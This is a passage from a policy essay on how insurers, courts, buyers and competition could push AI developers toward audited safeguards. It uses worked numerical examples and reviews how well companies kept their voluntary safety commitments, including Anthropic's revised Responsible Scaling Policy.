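A possible fine of $1 million alone won't make a reluctant company spend $20 million on filters. But the compliance condition also includes L, the other losses that follow a breach, and B, the benefit of being seen to comply. Insurers, courts, customers and rival companies can change both, often without any new law.

### What an audit is worth to an insurer

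Suppose an insurer covers companies that run AI customer-service agents. A company with good safeguards has a 2% chance each year of a $10 million loss, and one with poor safeguards has a 10% chance. Their expected losses are $200,000 and $1 million. If there are equal numbers of each and the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $600,000. Careful companies may then decide the insurance isn't worth the price and leave, which raises the premium for the rest.

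If an insurer can use a $100,000 audit to distinguish careful companies from careless ones, a careful company pays about $300,000 in total, half of what it paid before. A careless company could cut its premium by $800,000 a year by improving its safeguards. The insurer can also write the audit into the policy, for instance by excluding losses through any access route the auditor didn't examine.

An insurer has a good reason to reject lenient auditors, because it loses money more directly than most other readers of an audit report when the audit is wrong. If the audit wrongly passes a quarter of the careless companies, the average expected loss among companies that pass rises from $200,000 to $360,000.

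### What insurers do now

Many insurers are moving towards excluding AI from their coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries and damage that a business causes to others. The forms' definition of generative AI covers any trained model that can create content or responses (Big I, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). The law firm Jones Day (2026) warns policyholders to expect widespread adoption and notes that the insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion.

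It is still unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing to use them, but that the extent of their use might not be known until customers renewed their policies. Other insurers are adding explicit AI cover. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that one in five insurance professionals in a 2026 survey said their clients had suffered losses linked to AI.

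A blanket insurance exclusion does little for safety. It gives companies some incentive to be careful, because they bear their own losses, but it applies equally to those with good and bad safeguards. Without cover, there is no premium for an audit to lower.

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to connect the two. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including an Anthropic co-founder. Its standard, AIUC-1, has about 50 requirements for AI agents. In February 2026 the voice AI company ElevenLabs received an insurance policy for an AI agent, which TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes as the first of its kind. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, which are false statements by AI models.

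AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while accredited auditors collect evidence and write the reports. Zeltser compares AIUC with credit rating agencies, which inflated their paying clients' ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. That is a reasonable answer, but traditional insurers back AIUC's policies, so the strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. It is also too early to know whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

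### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

An insurer can cover one customer's losses with other customers' premiums only if they don't all have losses at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than $20 million. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model, and a single flaw would cause all their losses together, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year but has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Insurance Intel, in *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, calls this "AI as a shared failure mode" and argues that ordinary liability policies can't price it.

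In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The filing also disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for.

Freedman and Hadfield expect independent verification to let an insurance market develop, because insurers now have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk. Better audits would help insurers estimate how likely a disaster is, but wouldn't make the disaster smaller or stop it from hitting many policyholders at once.

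The US government dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires plant operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of an accident that exceeds it, up to a legal limit. A similar scheme for AI would at least get an insurer to examine each developer's safeguards. The limit on what the industry owes would weaken its incentive to prevent the worst accidents, so the scheme would also need compulsory audits. Allen (2026) makes an economic case for government help in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposing four measures to build an insurance market that would speed up the use of AI.

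### An audit as evidence of reasonable care

Someone who sues a company for negligence generally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the size of that harm. If filters costing $20 million would remove a 2% chance of $2 billion in damage, leaving them out looks negligent, because the expected damage is $40 million.

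An audit gives the court evidence from before the accident, when nobody knew what would happen. If the auditor tested the filters thoroughly and found them sound, the company has a good argument that it was careful. But the victim has an even better argument that the company was careless if the auditor warned that one route had no filter and the company did nothing.

A developer may be held liable even if its competitors behaved the same way. In a 1932 case, the *T.J. Hooper*, tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An audit that checks only against common practice therefore gives a developer limited protection.

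While audits remain voluntary, liability can discourage companies from getting them. A company that suspects its safeguards are weak may avoid commissioning a report that a victim's lawyer could later read to a jury. Compulsory audits prevent companies from opting out. Legal protection for audited companies is meant to make voluntary audits more attractive.

### Would a legal shield reward safety or paperwork?

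Supporters of liability shields say that companies need something in return for letting outsiders check their safeguards. Fathom lists "legal clarity" among the rewards that would attract companies to voluntary verification. The fear is that companies would gain immunity through shallow audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned that bad assessments could protect companies more than people, and this warning applies most strongly to liability shields.

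Suppose a company with weak safeguards has a 1% chance each year of having to pay a $2 billion judgment. Better safeguards cost $15 million a year and cut that chance to 0.1%. A shallow audit costs $500,000, and even the weak safeguards pass it. A demanding audit costs $2 million, and only the better safeguards pass it.

| Legal effect of passing | Yearly cost with weak safeguards | Yearly cost with better safeguards | Cheaper choice |
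|---|---|---|---|
| No shield and no audit | $20 million | $17 million | Better safeguards |
| Shallow audit halves the expected liability | $10.5 million | $16.5 million | Weak safeguards |
| Shallow audit gives full immunity | $0.5 million | $15.5 million | Weak safeguards |
| Demanding audit halves the expected liability | $20 million, because the company can't pass | $18 million | Better safeguards |

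Even a partial liability shield makes the company less safe if the audit is easy to pass. With the demanding audit, the company keeps its incentive to improve safeguards, but it is no safer than it would be without a shield. Offering the shield does give the company a reason to let an auditor in. That may matter a great deal in practice, because victims often can't prove which model or safeguard caused their loss, which makes lawsuits a weaker threat than in the example.

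The objection to liability shields is therefore strong as long as nobody can reliably tell a demanding audit from a shallow one. California's final SB 813, which treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, seems the safer rule for now. If legislators want to offer more, they could exempt companies that pass a demanding audit from punitive damages (extra sums meant to punish the defendant) while still letting victims recover their losses. The exemption should cover only the products and versions the auditor examined, and a company that hid evidence or ignored a finding should lose it.

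### Buyers and certification marks

A large customer can require safety measures in a contract even when no law does. If a government contract worth $25 million in profit requires filters on the partner's cloud, the company gains by spending $20 million on them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits of frontier AI in their purchasing rules, with the strongest requirements in fields such as health and defence. They would also require suppliers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

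An ordinary business customer can ask for the auditor's report, notice of any change to the filters, and the right to end the contract if an audit finding lapses. It should also check what a certificate covers. Zeltser advises customers of a company with an AIUC-1 certificate to identify which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor examined. A small customer has little bargaining power with a frontier developer, but an industry association could write standard terms for all its members.

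Buyers don't always want stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026 as they sought defence partnerships. A defence ministry may have good reasons for wanting a model that refuses less, but when it buys one, it rewards the developer for having fewer restrictions.

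Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the best-known example of private buyers and insurers creating a safety check. In 1893, insurers who were worried about electrical fires at the Chicago World's Fair sent an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the wiring. He opened a testing laboratory the next year with insurers' money. Manufacturers later paid for the tests and put UL's label on products that passed. UL's inspectors visited factories to check that new products still matched the tested ones. Insurers, shops and local building inspectors came to expect the label. US workplace rules now require many kinds of electrical equipment to be certified by a recognised laboratory such as UL.

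This history shows that products can become hard to sell without a private mark. It is less certain how many fires the mark prevented, because wiring and building codes improved over the same period. Electrical goods also suited the system unusually well, because buyers and insurers both wanted them to be safe. A faulty lamp can burn down the buyer's house, and the buyer's insurer then has to pay. But a customer whose chatbot has weak safeguards against biological misuse may never be harmed by them. Because a developer can change a filter at any time, while a lamp stays the same after it leaves the factory, buyers would also need a way to check whether an AI mark was still valid.

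### Two companies and a costly safeguard

Competition can make a company skip a safeguard that it would install if it trusted its rival to do the same. Suppose companies A and B each expect to earn $100 million from a new model, and the safeguard would cost each of them $20 million, including the cost of delay. Attackers target whichever company is unprotected, and an accident at one frightens the customers of both. Each company expects to lose $60 million from accidents if both skip the safeguard, $45 million if only one skips it, and nothing if both install it. A company that skips the safeguard while its rival installs it also launches sooner and takes $15 million of the rival's business.

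| | B installs | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A installs** | A earns $80 million, B earns $80 million | A earns $20 million, B earns $70 million |
| **A skips** | A earns $70 million, B earns $20 million | A earns $40 million, B earns $40 million |

Both do best if both install. But if A expects B to skip, A should skip too, because $40 million is better than $20 million. If q is the probability that B installs, A should install only if

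80q + 20(1 − q) > 70q + 40(1 − q)

which means that q must be above two-thirds. If A thinks there is only a 50% chance that B will keep a public promise to install, A skips. B reasons the same way about A, and they end up with $40 million each.

Now suppose an auditor checks B and publishes the result. The auditor notices a missing safeguard 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, A can be 83% sure that B has installed the safeguard, so A installs it too. If the auditor notices a missing safeguard only 40% of the time, a clean report raises A's confidence to just 62.5%, and A still skips the safeguard. In this example, the audit has to catch more than half of all missing safeguards to change A's decision. It also has to be public, because a confidential report, like the one AVERI gave Google about Gemini, can't reassure a rival.

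Checking isn't enough when a company can earn more by skipping safeguards than by installing them. If skipping lets a company take $35 million of its rival's business, it earns $90 million by skipping and $80 million by installing, even when it is certain that the rival will install. With an auditor who catches 80% of breaches, a penalty above $12.5 million would keep both companies installing, as long as each expected the other to. The states' maximum fine for a first violation is far below that, but losing a large contract or an insurance policy could cost as much.

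More competitors make trust harder. If A has four rivals and is 90% sure that each will install safeguards, the chance that all four do is only about 66%. That is just below the two-thirds A needs if a single unprotected rival does as much damage as B did.

### How well companies kept their promises

In the example, A gave B's unverified promise a 50% chance of being kept. Several studies have tried to measure how reliable real promises are. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight pledges that companies first made in July 2023, on subjects such as red-teaming and weight security.

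At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The Midas Project (2025) graded these companies after the publication deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute graded companies' safety practices more generally in its index.

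| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what they had published by the end of 2024 | Average 53%; OpenAI highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13% |
| The Midas Project | Letter grades for the 16 original Seoul signatories | Ten fell short; the best grade was B-, and six got an F |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria from other high-risk industries | Scores from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18% |
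| Future of Life Institute | Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 | Anthropic got C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |

These scores mostly measure what companies have disclosed, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything a company hadn't made public. The average score on weight security was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, but a company might protect its weights well and say nothing about it for security reasons. Some of the 11 also do little model development, so the pledge barely applied to them. A company could also score well by publishing a good policy and then ignoring it. The study couldn't show whether the pledges changed anything, because the companies might have done the same without them.

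It is much easier to check whether a company published a framework at all. Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments later, and by November 2025 eight of the 20 signatories hadn't published a framework as promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The published frameworks could have been much better using only existing practices. A company that copied the best one on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

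The index's reviewers may be stricter than most. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. But the index also found, independently of the reviewers' grades, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached stated danger levels.

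### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

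The main reason Anthropic (2026) gives is the problem in the two-company example. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that no company could meet the highest security standard alone. It also says the old policy worked in some ways, because it pushed Anthropic to build its filters against biological misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

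Critics question whether Anthropic should have been able to withdraw its old promise so easily. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety pledges worthless. Williams and Freund worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse. They also point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones, so the promise was always weaker than many people believed.

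Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger a pause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. The new policy also requires a public report on risks every three to six months and a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires outside review of the risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

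Anthropic's reasoning is sound but incomplete, and it makes verification more important. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the catastrophic risk and its own protections fall short of theirs. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met. Published audits of every developer could supply much of that information. An outside body should also decide whether the evidence is strong enough, since Anthropic has a commercial reason to find it too weak.

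A company can pause training without having promised to. Sellers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. The delay is better evidence of caution than a pledge would have been, but rivals can't plan around it because Anthropic could reverse it at any time.

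### Developers that these pressures barely reach

Developers that publish their models' weights avoid much of this pressure. Anyone can download such a model without signing a contract, so there may be no customer to demand an audit. Mistral told Axios that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need. An insurer or a court can require those businesses to do so, but a criminal running a private copy has no insurer and doesn't want the controls.

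Chinese developers are largely beyond the reach of American courts and insurers unless they have assets or customers in the United States. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by November 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba hadn't published one by June 2026, and neither answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Foreign businesses that buy access to Chinese developers' hosted models could ask for audits, but they may care more about a low price.

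xAI also ignored the survey and received a failing grade, so bad publicity seems to have had little effect on it. It is within reach of US courts, and its owner, SpaceX, is rich enough to pay a large judgment. A small developer is a harder case because, like a small evaluation firm, it can't lose more than it owns. Requiring such a company to carry insurance would give someone with more to lose a reason to check its safeguards.

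Buyers also have no influence over a model that a developer uses only internally, because there is no customer contract or certification mark to attach conditions to. The model's agents may still have wide access to the developer's own systems. If an agent breaks into another company, the victim can sue only after the damage is done, and only if it can trace the attack.
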